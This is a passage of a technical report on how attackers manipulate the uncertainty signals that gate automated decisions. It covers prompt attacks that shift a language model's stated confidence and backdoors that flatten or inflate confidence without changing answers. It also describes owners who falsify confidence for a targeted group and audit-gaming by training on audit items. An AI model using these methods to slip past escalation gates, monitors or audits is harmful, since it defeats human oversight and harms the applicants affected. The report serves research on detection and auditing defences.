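The gate missed these answers even though they usually had lower confidence than correct ones. Most clean answers had a confidence close to 1, but for a few it was much lower. To keep false alarms at 5%, the operator had to set the threshold among those few, at 0.62 to 0.70. A wrong answer with a confidence of 0.80 would score lower than most clean answers and still pass.

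A common measure of detectors hides this problem. It gives the chance that a randomly chosen attacked answer looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For the note claiming certainty, confidence scored 0.70 to 0.79 on this measure, although the gate missed almost every attack. Yao and colleagues recommend also reporting the share of attacks caught at the false-alarm rate the operator will use. Their figures for the plain note are rough, with uncertainty intervals from 21% to 100% across the three models, but the result for the stronger note was similar on all three.

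A second opinion from another of these models rarely helped. In the cases where the stronger note had changed the first model's answer, the second model read the same attacked article and chose the same wrong topic 99% to 100% of the time. The models' errors are not independent, as with the panels of models that read the same peer messages.

Testing can reveal that no threshold works. *One Word Opens the Gate* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram, 2026) examined decision models that approve or block the actions of AI agents. In one test, lowering the probability needed to block an action from 0.50 to 0.40 reduced the share of attacked cases that wrongly got through from 68.7% to 10.0%. But the share of clean cases wrongly blocked rose from 26.0% to 70.7%, and at 0.30 the model blocked everything.

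On another of Yao and colleagues' systems, a stronger attack reversed the order, giving the attacker's answers a higher median confidence (0.98) than the clean ones (0.91). Raising the threshold on that system would escalate many clean answers before it caught most of the attacks.

If an operator finds a usable threshold, it holds only for attacks like those in the test, as do thresholds calibrated on attacked images or peer messages. The test should therefore search for text that makes the wrong answer as confident as possible instead of stopping at the first change. The operator should repeat the test after every model update.

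Birur and colleagues spent $32.27 in total on searches against all seven models, so an operator can afford to test at least as many queries as a typical attacker. If exposure remains too high, the operator can send every decision that depends on applicant-written text to a human and automate only those based on independently verified records.

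## Language models' own confidence, altered through prompts or weights

The decision models in the previous section return a probability for every permitted answer. Most language models write free text instead, so an operator who wants a confidence score has to derive one. The operator can read the probabilities the model gave to the words it wrote, ask the model how sure it is, or repeat the question and see how often the answers agree. An attacker who controls the prompt or the model's weights can influence all three measures.

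### Three sources of confidence

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole text, which depends on the wording as well as the content. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, and the model could give four answers:

| Text of the answer | Probability |
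|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 0.40 |
| "It's Canberra" | 0.30 |
| "The capital is Canberra" | 0.10 |
| "Sydney" | 0.20 |

The most likely text has a probability of only 0.40, but about eight in ten repeated answers would name Canberra. If the user also asks for a confidence, the model might state 95%. A gate with a threshold of 0.75 would escalate the question if it used the text's probability, but act if it used the agreement among repeated answers or the stated confidence. With a threshold of 0.90, it would act only if it used the stated confidence.

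Semantic entropy measures agreement among repeated answers by meaning. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) credits the method to Farquhar and colleagues (2024). As *HalluScan* (2026) describes it, the system samples K answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other, which a second language model judges. If p_k is the share of answers in group k, the semantic entropy is

H = −Σ_k p_k log p_k.

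If eight of ten answers are Canberra and two are Sydney, the entropy is 0.50. Treating each different wording as a separate answer would give about 1.28. The entropy is zero when all ten answers agree and 2.30 when all ten differ.

In *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy*, Karimi, Meyappan and Samavi (2026) gate answers using a version of this score and a conformal threshold that limits the error rate among accepted answers. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, their score reached 0.88 and token entropy 0.65 on the detector measure described earlier, where 0.5 is chance. But a model can give the same wrong answer every time, and *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) notes that such consistently confident errors remain hard to detect.

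In reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, token probabilities can also disagree with the results of repeated sampling. Suppose half of a model's lines of reasoning end in option B and half in option C. After writing "so the answer is B", the model may give the letter B a probability near 1, even though repeated sampling would produce B only about half the time.

Models also don't reliably act on the confidence they state. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) told models to answer or abstain based on their confidence, with a penalty for wrong answers, but their behaviour hardly changed. An operator who uses stated confidence should therefore have separate software apply the threshold for abstaining.

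### Lowering the confidence a model states

In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Obadinma and Zhu (2025) studied an attacker who sees only the text a model returns, including its stated confidence. The attacker can change the user's question, the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) or a worked example in the prompt. The altered text must stay similar to the original according to an automatic score.

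Some attacks delete each word in turn to measure how much the stated confidence changes, then replace the most influential words with synonyms or misspellings. Others try random changes and keep those that lower the confidence. Obadinma and Zhu tested mainly Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5, with smaller tests on two larger models. They used medical questions, questions about common misconceptions and questions that need several steps of reasoning. The table shows attacks on the user's question.

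| Models | Attack | Average fall in stated confidence | Questions on which confidence fell | Correct answers that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, GPT-3.5 | Synonyms | 5.8 points | 29.3% | 22.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, GPT-3.5 | Random word changes | 7.6 points | 42.5% | 42.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | Random word changes | 4.7 points | 32.5% | 26.6% |
| GPT-4o | Random word changes | 4.8 points | 37.9% | 13.3% |

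For the first two models, confidence fell by about 18 points on the questions where the attack worked, enough to lower an answer's confidence from 0.90 to 0.72 and send it to a human. Some of the changed answers may be right for the new question, because random word changes include deletions, and a sentence that has lost the word "not" can still score as similar to the original.

How much random word changes lowered GPT-3.5's stated confidence depended heavily on how the operator asked for it. When the model gave a confidence for each step of its reasoning and then an overall one, the changes lowered its overall confidence from 85.5% to 66.9% on the multi-step questions. When it gave only an answer and a confidence, its average confidence fell by one percentage point.

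A second kind of attack adds the same words to every prompt. A program starts with random lists of words related to uncertainty, keeps the lists that lower confidence most on a set of training questions, and recombines them over many rounds. If the attacker places the final list in the system prompt, it also affects the model's confidence when other users ask questions later. On Llama-3-8B, these lists lowered average confidence by 10.3 points, and by 29.5 points in the worst case. A version of the attack that produces more natural text lowered it by 3.4 points on Llama-3-8B and 6.7 on GPT-3.5.

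None of these attacks is designed to raise confidence. Obadinma and Zhu say that raising it is possible, but that there is less room to do so because the models are already very confident. That is true on average, but an attacker who wants to get answers past a confidence threshold only needs to raise the confidence of the few that fall below it.

Stated confidence can also fail by staying the same when it should fall. Obadinma and Zhu removed words from questions, starting with the most influential, and average confidence stayed within 15% of its original level even when most of the question was gone. Attacks designed only to cause wrong answers lowered it by at most 5%. An attacker who changes the answer may therefore not need to manipulate the stated confidence, which will probably still be high enough to pass a confidence check.

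Explicit instructions to be more or less confident produced much larger shifts. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) found a similar effect from permission to abstain. It gave models a transcript that contained no information about the question, so abstaining was the only sound response. One small Llama model abstained 91% of the time when the prompt allowed it and 58% when the prompt didn't mention it. Six other models almost always abstained under both prompts. When the prompt pressured the models to answer, however, the abstention rates of several, including GPT-5.2, varied widely with the exact phrasing. A test with a single prompt is therefore a poor guide to how often a model will abstain under attack.

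Obadinma and Zhu tried several existing defences against the natural-sounding word lists. Two of them try to break the attack by altering the prompt, either paraphrasing it or making many copies with random changes. Paraphrasing changed Llama-3-8B's confidence on 34% to 92% of clean prompts, depending on the setting. In one setting, confidence on attacked prompts was 34.5 points below its original level after paraphrasing. Two filters, one of which looks for improbable text, missed most of the attacks in most settings.

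### Rewording questions for reasoning models

*Jailbreaks for Black-Box Uncertainty Quantification in Large Reasoning Models* (Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues, 2026) gives indirect evidence, from newer reasoning models, about attacks on agreement among samples. It applies techniques from jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training, to harmless questions in order to improve uncertainty estimates. The study did not involve an attacker or test defences, but its results show how much the form of a question can affect agreement.

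They start from the observation that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, tends to make it overconfident. In their idealised model, training turns the original probability π_ref(t | x) of a line of reasoning t on question x into

π_β(t | x) = π_ref(t | x) · exp(R(x, t)/β) / Z,

where R is the reward, Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, and β controls how closely the model must stay to its original behaviour. Suppose two lines of reasoning start with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the first earns one more unit of reward. With β = 1, the first rises to 0.80. With β = 0.25, it rises to 0.99, and ten samples will usually all agree. Biéchy and colleagues prove that, for an overconfident model of this kind, a prompt that has the effect of raising β somewhat reduces the calibration error, given enough samples.

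The study tested four models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, on two sets of difficult exam questions and one task of guessing personal attributes from online posts. For every method except stated confidence, the score was the share of ten answers that matched the most common one. The table compares each method with asking the same question ten times.

| Method | Change in calibration error | Change in entropy of the answers |
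|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | +8.6% | – |
| Paraphrased questions | −3.1% | – |
| Random characters added | −2.9% | +11.8% |
| One word drawn as a picture made of characters | −13.8% | +47.7% |
| Question split into parts to reassemble | −15.8% | +64.6% |

Average accuracy stayed within 2.5 percentage points for all methods. Splitting the question raised GPT-5.6 Luna's entropy by 57.9%, so the effect isn't limited to small open models. The researchers can't verify that the rewording acts like a higher β. They show only two of the expected effects, more varied answers and more varied reasoning.

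The operator chose the rewording here and benefited from it. If the operator instead sets a threshold using plain questions, an attacker could use the same rewording as an underconfidence attack. The answers would be about as accurate but would agree with each other less often, so the gate would escalate more of them. Nobody seems to have measured how many would cross a typical threshold.

Repeated sampling offers little protection against attacks that raise confidence in a wrong answer. All ten answers come from the same prompt, so if the attacker's text leads the model to a wrong answer, the samples can agree on it, much as a panel of models did when given the same peer messages.

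### A backdoor that leaves the answer alone

An attacker with access to the weights can install a backdoor, which works like the trigger attacks on training data described earlier. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), a short, odd phrase makes a model agree with any wrong answer the user suggests, but its accuracy on ordinary questions stays the same.

Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty is Fragile*, built a backdoor that changes the uncertainty instead of the answer. Their attacker takes a published model, trains it further on altered data and doesn't need to know how its developers trained it. They used 2,000 multiple-choice questions with six options each and put a trigger in half of them. The training minimises

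λ · KL(U ‖ P(x with trigger)) + cross-entropy with the model's original answer.

In the first term, P is the model's probability distribution over the six options, U is the uniform distribution over them, and λ is the term's weight. The second term penalises any change in the model's most likely answer. The two goals hardly conflict. If the model gives one option 0.90 and the others 0.02 each, the divergence from U is 1.49. If it gives the first option 0.20 and the others 0.16 each, the divergence is only 0.004, and the first option is still the most likely.

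At a threshold that admits options with a probability of at least 0.10, the prediction set would grow from one option to all six. At a threshold of 0.42, as in this report's first example, the set would be empty. The gate would escalate the question in both cases.

Zeng and colleagues tried three kinds of trigger: a short inserted text, a small change in the phrase that introduces the answer, and a Shakespearean style. With the inserted text, the attack succeeded on 100% of test questions for Qwen2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and on 97.2% for Yi-34B. They count any increase in uncertainty as a success, so these rates don't show how many questions a gate would escalate.

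The backdoor also worked on prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning and on biomedical exam questions. It was less reliable for Mistral, with success rates of 76.8% on the reasoning prompts and 57.2% on the exam questions. The 57.2% could be a weak effect, because even a harmless change in wording might raise entropy on about half of all questions.

Three defences did little against the inserted text in Mistral:

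| Defence | Attack success afterwards |
|---|---|
| Further training on 2,000 clean questions | 100% |
| Removing words that make the input less probable | 98% |
| Removing the 20% of weights closest to zero | 76.8% |

The experiments covered only multiple-choice questions and only increases in uncertainty. The same formula would also work with a different target, such as 0.98 for the preferred answer, which would make the gate act on the model's mistakes. The attack leaves the answer unchanged only if the system picks the most probable option. A system that samples from the flattened distribution above would choose the original option just 20% of the time, and the attack would show up as a fall in accuracy.

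Later work gives more options to attackers with access to a model's weights. *CORVUS* (2026) trains small add-ons that reshape a model's token uncertainty and internal signals without changing its answer. *Unreal Thinking* (2026) describes a backdoor that changes the written reasoning as well as the final output, so an operator can't rely on the reasoning to expose the attack.

Research on defences has concentrated on backdoors that change the output. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes removing unknown backdoors by exploiting internal mechanisms they share with a known one. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) checks whether a text classifier's explanations fit the input, and sets its alarm thresholds from 256 clean examples without knowing the trigger. The attacks in its tests all push the classifier towards a chosen label. A backdoor that does not change the label might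 not change the explanation either, and no published work seems to have tested either defence on such a backdoor.

### What calibration can reveal

As with peer messages, an operator can calibrate on simulated prompt attacks, but the result depends on which attacks the operator tries. As a control, Obadinma and Zhu added random words about uncertainty to the system prompt. This lowered Llama-3-8B's average confidence by 0.3 points, while the lists their program selected from the same kind of words lowered it by 10.3. An operator who simulated the attack with random words would have concluded that it was harmless.

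Limiting what the attacker can change is more reliable. The operator writes the system prompt and can compare it with a stored copy before every request to rule out hidden additions, which requires no statistics. The user's question is harder to protect because the system has to accept new text.

With a backdoor, the operator doesn't know which trigger to simulate. Suppose a sound model and a backdoored one behave identically on every input without the trigger. If no calibration question contains the trigger, both models produce the same scores, threshold and calibration error. Good calibration on clean data is therefore no evidence against a backdoor, however much clean data the operator uses.

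Some triggers occur in ordinary text. If a share r of normal questions contains the trigger, the chance that n calibration questions all lack it is (1 − r)ⁿ. For r = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this is 37%, so the operator would probably have at least one example, but could easily overlook one strange score among 1,000. An attacker can keep the trigger out of the calibration data by choosing a phrase that nobody would write by accident. The trigger that changes the phrase before the answer is riskier for the attacker, because an operator who calibrates with several prompt formats might use it by chance.

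The operator has a better chance of noticing the attack once it begins, at least if it raises uncertainty. The gate then sends the affected questions to reviewers, who will find that the model's preferred answer is usually right and may notice that the questions share an odd phrase. If the backdoor lowers uncertainty, the affected questions don't reach reviewers, as with other overconfidence attacks, and a random audit of automatic actions may miss a rare trigger.

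Recalibrating on clean data can't repair a backdoored model's confidence, because the defender doesn't know the trigger and the attacker has chosen how the model responds to it. The defender can instead check where the weights came from, for example by confirming that the file matches the original developer's release. This catches changes made after the release, but not a backdoor added by the developer.

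### Combining several signals

Combined scores often detect ordinary errors better than any single score. *From Tokens to Semantics* reports that token and semantic uncertainty fail on different questions, and uses both. Combining scores also appears to help against known attacks. *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (Abouzaid, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combined entropy, uncertainty and geometric features of a model's internal states, and reduced attack success by up to 62% on familiar kinds of data. That figure is a best case, and an attacker who knows the combined score can optimise against it directly.

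Requiring several confidence signals to agree helps more if they fail independently. Suppose each of three signals would let through 10% of wrong answers, and the gate accepts an answer only if all three do. If the signals fail independently, 0.1% of wrong answers pass, but if one change to the prompt makes all three fail together, 10% still pass.

The three signals in this section are closely linked. Repeated answers are sampled from the model's token probabilities, so the backdoor that flattens those probabilities also makes the answers vary more. Some versions of semantic entropy also use the probabilities directly. *OpenHalDet* (2026) weights each sampled answer by the probability the model gave to its text, so an attacker who changes those probabilities changes the score even if the answers stay the same. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) set up an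 automated search for prompts that disrupt token probabilities and two measures of agreement at the same time while preserving accuracy.

An attack's success also depends on the rule for combining the signals. *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes the CoCoA score, which multiplies a measure based on the model's confidence in one answer by that answer's average disagreement with other samples. If an attacker gets all the samples to agree, the score is zero, however unsure the model was about its tokens. A gate that requires every signal to pass is harder to fool this way, but an underconfidence attack can more easily make it reject answers, because lowering one signal is enough.

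An operator could also treat a gap between stated confidence and token probabilities as a warning. Obadinma and Zhu found that their attacks widened this gap. Zeng and colleagues' training doesn't target stated confidence, so their backdoor might leave a similar gap. But the gap is also large in the Canberra example, which involves no attack, and an attacker with access to the weights could train the model to state confidence that matches its token probabilities.

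Adding a signal helps most when the attacker can't influence it. A gate that requires every signal to pass can't act wrongly more often than it would on the uninfluenced signal alone, as when debate serves only as a veto. Against a backdoor, the extra signal could come from a different developer's model, provided the two models don't share the altered weights. Against a prompt attack, the extra signal has to come from information the attacker didn't write, since a second model reading the same text is often fooled too.

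## When the model's owner falsifies the uncertainty

A model's owner can also be the attacker. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a lender that wants to turn away a certain group of applicants without openly rejecting them. The lender makes its model report low confidence for the group, which sends these applicants to a slow and demanding review, and many give up. Regulators see few rejections, and the model's answers are as accurate as before. Outsiders can also lower a model's confidence, as in the underconfidence attacks on image classifiers, but they have to alter its input, whereas the owner can build the low confidence into the model itself.

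The defender is now an auditor or a refused applicant, and the owner usually won't let either of them inspect the model.

### An accurate model with a false score

Suppose the lender's model predicts whether applicants will repay, and the gate acts on answers with confidence of at least 0.80. An auditor has records of 1,000 applicants and knows which repaid.

| Applicants | Number | Right answers | Honest confidence | Falsified confidence |
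|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted group | 20 | 19 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Borderline cases | 30 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Toss-ups | 70 | 35 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Everyone else | 880 | 836 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Both versions of the model are right about 908 applicants, so an accuracy audit finds nothing wrong, even if accuracy is measured separately for the targeted group. But the gate, which previously decided all 20 of the group's cases automatically, now escalates every one.

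The apparent size of the falsification depends on how the auditor groups the applicants. Within the targeted group, the model's confidence is 35 points below its success rate. An auditor who doesn't know which group to check might instead group everyone by confidence. The 50 applicants now at 0.60 include both the targeted ones and the borderline cases, and the model is right about 37 of them, or 74%, so the gap shrinks to 14 points. The expected calibration error, which weights each gap by its share of applicants, is only 0.05 × 0.14 = 0.007.

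### Lowering confidence without changing the answer

Rabanser and colleagues first prove that an owner can build such a model from any feed-forward neural network. The owner picks a region by setting limits on some of the input's features, such as age and credit score. Extra neurons detect whether each feature lies within its limits. Inside the region, these neurons add a chosen constant to the network's raw output for each class. If the raw outputs are 3 for "repays" and 0 for "defaults", the model's confidence in "repays" is 0.95. Adding 2.6 to the output for "defaults" lowers that confidence to 0.60. The outputs stay the same outside the region, except in a strip along its edge that the owner can make as thin as they like.

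A fixed constant is a crude tool, because it would reverse the answer for an applicant whose raw outputs were 2 and 0. The practical attack, called Mirage, therefore uses training. Outside the region, the owner trains the model in the ordinary way. Inside it, the owner minimises KL(f(· | x) ‖ t), where f(· | x) is the model's distribution over C classes and t is a target distribution:

t(correct class) = ε + (1 − ε)/C,
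t(any other class) = (1 − ε)/C.

With two classes and ε = 0.2, the target probabilities are 0.60 for the correct class and 0.40 for the other. The method resembles the language-model backdoor that flattened the probabilities of six options, but here the trigger is a person's own characteristics.

In the experiments, the owner trained a model normally, calibrated it with temperature scaling and then trained it further with Mirage. Each pair of figures gives the value before and after the attack.

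| Task | Targeted group | Share of data | Overall accuracy | Accuracy in the group | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan repayment (Credit) | Under 35, credit score below 600, home-improvement loan | 2.2% | 91.7%, 91.8% | 93.6%, 93.7% | 0.009, 0.029 |
| Income above $50,000 (Adult) | Married, in professional jobs | 8.4% | 85.0%, 84.9% | 76.3%, 76.3% | 0.011, 0.023 |
| Age from a photograph (UTKFace) | White men | 22.9% | 56.9%, 57.0% | 61.7%, 61.8% | 0.067, 0.173 |
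| Objects in photographs (CIFAR-100) | Willow trees | 1.0% | 84.0%, 83.9% | 92.0%, 92.2% | 0.066, 0.182 |
| Synthetic points | A rectangle within one class | 5.3% | 97.6%, 97.6% | 100%, 100% | 0.033, 0.091 |

Accuracy hardly changed, but calibration error at least doubled in every case. The attack also works on regression models that predict a mean and a variance. In a test on synthetic data, Rabanser and colleagues trained such a model to report a falsely high variance over one interval of inputs.

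### Proving calibration without revealing the model

An auditor could expose the lender in the example by comparing the model's confidence with outcomes. But the lender may refuse to hand over a model it regards as a trade secret, and if the auditor asks only for the model's confidence scores, the lender can invent them.

Rabanser and colleagues propose a safeguard, Confidential Guardian, that addresses this with a zero-knowledge proof. Such a proof lets one party convince another that a statement about hidden information is true without revealing anything else about that information. Here, the owner proves to an auditor that the hidden model's confidence scores on a given reference dataset are well calibrated. The owner can always convince the auditor if this is true and has almost no chance if it is false.

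The owner first sends the auditor a cryptographic commitment to the model, which keeps the model hidden but prevents the owner from swapping it later. For each reference item, the owner then proves that the hidden answer and confidence come from the committed model. The protocol sorts the items into bins by confidence and keeps hidden totals for each bin of the number of items, the sum of their confidences and the number of right answers. Finally, the owner proves that the gap between average confidence and accuracy is below a public tolerance in every bin, and the auditor learns only whether the model passed.

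To stop the owner from changing a hidden number x along the way, the protocol gives the owner a tag M and the auditor two secret keys, K and Δ, such that

M = K + Δ · x.

With K = 20, Δ = 7 and x = 3, the tag is 41. An owner who wanted to claim that x was 5 would need the tag 55, but couldn't calculate it without knowing Δ. Real protocols use numbers too large to guess. Tags for two numbers add up to a valid tag for their sum, so computing the bin totals takes little computation.

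Proving each model output is the most resource-intensive step. The table gives the resources used per reference item, as Rabanser and colleagues reported in 2025 for a laptop acting as both owner and auditor. The totals are these figures multiplied by the size of each test set.

| Model | Time per item | Data sent per item | Time for the whole set | Data for the whole set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 0.42 seconds | 2.79 MB | 63 minutes | 25 GB |
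| Adult | 0.73 seconds | 4.84 MB | 2 hours | 47 GB |
| UTKFace | 333 seconds | 1.27 GB | 18 days | 6 TB |

The overhead figures for UTKFace are estimates, because the researchers ran the full protocol only on the smaller models. For large models, they suggest splitting the work between machines or using fewer reference items.

A successful audit certifies the committed model, but the institution might use another one afterwards. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) describes a platform that switches to a more lenient model during an audit. To rule out a switch, the institution has to prove that the score for every later decision came from the committed model. This is feasible for a small lending model, but for a model like the one for UTKFace, each proof would take more than five minutes. The institution must also apply the same published threshold to everyone, since a lender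 that reports scores accurately could still require a score of 0.99 from one group and 0.80 from the rest.

### How large an error should raise an alarm

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an auditor might tolerate an expected calibration error between 0.01 and 0.03, because even honest models are imperfect. At 0.03, the honest and falsified versions of each model in their experiments get the same result. Both versions pass for Credit and Adult, and both fail for the other three. A tolerance of 0.02 would separate the two versions for Credit and Adult but still fail the honest versions of the other three. They therefore recommend that auditors first study how well calibrated honest models usually are in the same field.

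The attack is easier to see when bins are checked one at a time, as in their protocol. In the bin that the attack targeted, the gap ranged from 0.09 for Adult to 0.58 for the willow trees. However, they don't give a false-alarm rate for models with honest owners, and small bins often show large gaps by chance. With 25 applicants in a bin and a true success rate of 60%, the measured rate has a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points.

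The owner can make the attack less visible by reducing confidence by a smaller amount. On the Credit data, aiming for a confidence of 0.90 instead of 0.60 reduced the gap in the targeted bin from 0.114 to 0.042. But it also made the group's scores overlap much more with everyone else's, so a gate that rejected the group would reject many other applicants too. Rabanser and colleagues argue that the attacker must therefore choose between a useful attack and a hidden one.

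The willow result probably makes detection look easier than it is. Willows are 1% of the images, and changing the scores of 1% of images can change the expected calibration error by at most 0.02. The reported rise was 0.116, so most of it must come from other images, perhaps because the extra training undid the temperature scaling. If the owner recalibrated the scores on the other images afterwards, the error would rise much less.

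A more careful owner could also make the errors cancel. In the lending example, suppose the lender raises the confidence of the 70 toss-ups from 0.50 to 0.60. There are now 120 applicants at 0.60, and the model is right about 72 of them, or 60%. Every bin is perfectly calibrated, but the gate still escalates the whole targeted group. The experiments don't include an owner who does this. Rabanser's doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), explains why calibration alone can't correct errors in how a model ranks cases, and this lender has made such an error on purpose.

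To catch an owner who falsifies the model's uncertainty for one group, the auditor has to measure calibration within that group. If the model were right for 60% of the group's applicants, it would be right for 19 or more in a sample of 20 only about once in 2,000 audits. A small sample is therefore enough if the auditor chooses the group in advance, but an auditor who searches through thousands of groups will find some equally striking results by chance.

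### Reference data that the owner has not seen

To detect the attack, the reference data must include enough people from the affected group. The attack became harder to detect as Rabanser and colleagues removed more of the group from the reference set. Slight underconfidence remained even after they removed the whole group, probably because the attack had also affected similar cases just outside the region.

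The auditor may have difficulty finding such people with known outcomes, because the lender will have few repayment records for applicants it has been driving away. The auditor may need records from other lenders, or from before the attack began.

Confidential Guardian also has a version in which the owner supplies the reference data and keeps them hidden, but the auditor then has to trust the owner to choose representative cases. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) examines the related problem of owners passing fairness audits by manipulating the distribution of the data, and how well statistical tests detect this.

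If the auditor supplies the data, the owner must not see them before committing to a model. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026), which shares authors with Confidential Guardian, describes an attack by an owner who does see them first. The attacker puts the audit items into the training data with the correct labels and surrounds each one with nearly identical items that have wrong labels. A decision tree trained on these data gives right answers on the audit items and wrong ones almost everywhere else. In one experiment, the model's accuracy was over 99% on the audit data and under 30% on new data from the same source.

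A zero-knowledge proof doesn't stop the owner from falsifying the uncertainty through the data, because the statement it proves is true. Proving that the owner trained the model correctly doesn't help either, since the owner followed the training procedure and falsified only the data. Luck and colleagues examined nine published auditing methods and judged six to be at least partly vulnerable.

They didn't examine Confidential Guardian, and nobody seems to have tried the attack on a calibration audit. But the existence proof suggests that the owner could place a tiny region around each reference applicant in the targeted group and restore the unfalsified confidence only there. Rabanser and colleagues mention the cost of collecting data that the owner hasn't seen, but their protocol treats the reference set as public and doesn't require the owner to commit before seeing it.

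Luck and colleagues' remedy is a fixed order of steps. The owner commits to the model, the auditor then draws a fresh random sample, and only then does the owner prove the result. The model can't depend on a sample that didn't exist when the owner committed to it. For an accuracy audit with n items, the chance that the measured error rate is off by more than δ is at most

2 · exp(−2nδ²).

With 10,000 items and δ = 0.02, this is below 0.001. By the same bound, the auditor needs about 380 members of a group to measure its success rate to within 10 points with equal reliability. If the group makes up 2.16% of applicants, as in the Credit data, a random sample would have to include about 17,600 people to contain that many, and the proof would take about two hours. If the auditor knew the group and could sample it directly, the proof would take less than three minutes.

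The owner usually sees the sample during the audit, so the auditor can't safely reuse it for the next version of the model. Keeping the sample secret would avoid this. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* derives limits on how much unfairness a platform can hide while the auditor's labelled data stay confidential. Keeping the sample secret in a zero-knowledge audit requires further cryptography that lets the model run on data its owner can't see.

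### Honest and deliberate underconfidence

A failed calibration audit doesn't establish bad intent. Models can become miscalibrated by accident, especially for groups with little training data, and Rabanser and colleagues treat a failure as a reason to investigate. The investigator learns from the proof only that the model failed.

A gate that passes an audit may also still treat groups unequally. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) points out that abstention can widen existing disparities when a model's uncertainty is concentrated in under-represented groups. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) makes a similar criticism of confidence thresholds and proposes abstaining only when the data rule out every consistent answer for a subgroup. If a model is right about 60% of a group's members and reports a confidence of 0.60, its confidence is accurate, but the group still waits longer for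 decisions.

If the auditor finds that a group's confidence is falsely low, one repair is to refit that group's scores on fresh data. In the lending example, this would raise the confidence for all 20 targeted applicants from 0.60 back to 0.95, and the gate would act on their cases again. The repair holds only if the owner is bound to both the model and the correction. It also can't restore information the attack removed. Mirage pushes the group's scores towards a single value, so the one wrong answer would also get 0.95 confidence.

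An owner can avoid a calibration failure by making the model less accurate for the targeted group. Rabanser and colleagues tested something close to this when they set ε to 0, which removes the incentive to keep the right label. On the Credit data, accuracy in the group fell from 93.6% to 51.3%. Because confidence fell too, the expected calibration error was only 0.014, within the suggested tolerance. They say that an accuracy audit would easily detect this version, but the group is so small that overall accuracy fell only from 91.7% to 91.0%. An auditor who didn't know how accurate the model was before the change could miss it. Checking accuracy within the group would reveal the poor performance, but the auditor would need a comparison, such as a model trained independently on similar data, to show that the owner could have done better.

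## Forecasting against an opponent who sees each forecast

The attackers described so far change inputs, messages, data or model weights, but not the correct answer. Some opponents can also choose the outcome that a system predicts. Suppose that each morning a bank announces the probability that a fraud ring will attack its payment system that day. If the ring reads the forecast before deciding whether to attack, it can make the forecast wrong.

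Foster and Hart (2018), in *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics*, describe this as a repeated game. In each of T rounds, the forecaster announces a probability p, and the opponent then decides whether the event happens. They measure the forecaster's error by the calibration score

K = Σ_p (n(p)/T) · |ȳ(p) − p|,

where n(p) is the number of rounds with forecast p, and ȳ(p) is the share of those rounds in which the event happened. This is the expected calibration error from earlier sections, with a separate bin for every forecast value.

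### Why a visible forecast can't stay calibrated

The opponent only needs to make the event happen exactly when the forecast is below 0.5. For any value p below 0.5 that the forecaster has used, the event happened in every round with that forecast, so ȳ(p) is 1 and the gap is 1 − p, which is more than 0.5. If p is 0.5 or higher, the event never happened in those rounds, so the gap is p, which is at least 0.5. The score K is a weighted average of these gaps, so it is at least 0.5 after any number of rounds.

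Refitting the forecasts to past outcomes doesn't help, even when the bank has all the data it needs, because the opponent responds to the new forecasts. Suppose the bank notices that an attack followed every forecast of 0.3, and starts announcing 1 on such days instead. The ring then doesn't attack, and the gap between forecast and outcome on those days rises from 0.7 to 1.

Keeping the forecast secret doesn't help either if the bank computes it by a fixed rule that the ring knows, because the ring can compute it too. So no deterministic forecaster can guarantee calibration, a result that Foster and Hart credit to 1985 papers by Oakes and Dawid.

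### Random forecasts and the hidden draw

Foster and Vohra showed in 1998 that a forecaster can guarantee calibration by choosing forecasts at random. The opponent may know the full history and the odds of each forecast, but has to choose the outcome before learning which forecast the forecaster has drawn.

Under a simple rule of this kind, the forecaster chooses between two neighbouring forecasts. For each forecast value, the forecaster keeps a running total of outcomes minus forecasts, where an outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A positive total means the forecasts were too low. Suppose the total is +6 at a forecast of 0.4 and −3 at a forecast of 0.5. The forecaster announces 0.4 with probability 1/3 and 0.5 with probability 2/3 to keep the sum of the squared totals, now 45, from growing quickly.

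| What the opponent does | Average increase in the sum of squares |
|---|---|
| Makes the event happen | 0.69 |
| Prevents the event | 0.62 |
| Sees the draw, then picks the more harmful outcome | 4.69 |

The odds make the opponent's two options almost equally harmful, so the opponent gains little by choosing between them. A suitable pair of neighbouring forecasts always exists, because the total can't be negative at a forecast of 0 or positive at a forecast of 1. With many rounds and closely spaced forecasts, the average error becomes small. But an opponent who sees the draw can push the total at 0.4 further up and the total at 0.5 further down, so the errors no longer cancel.

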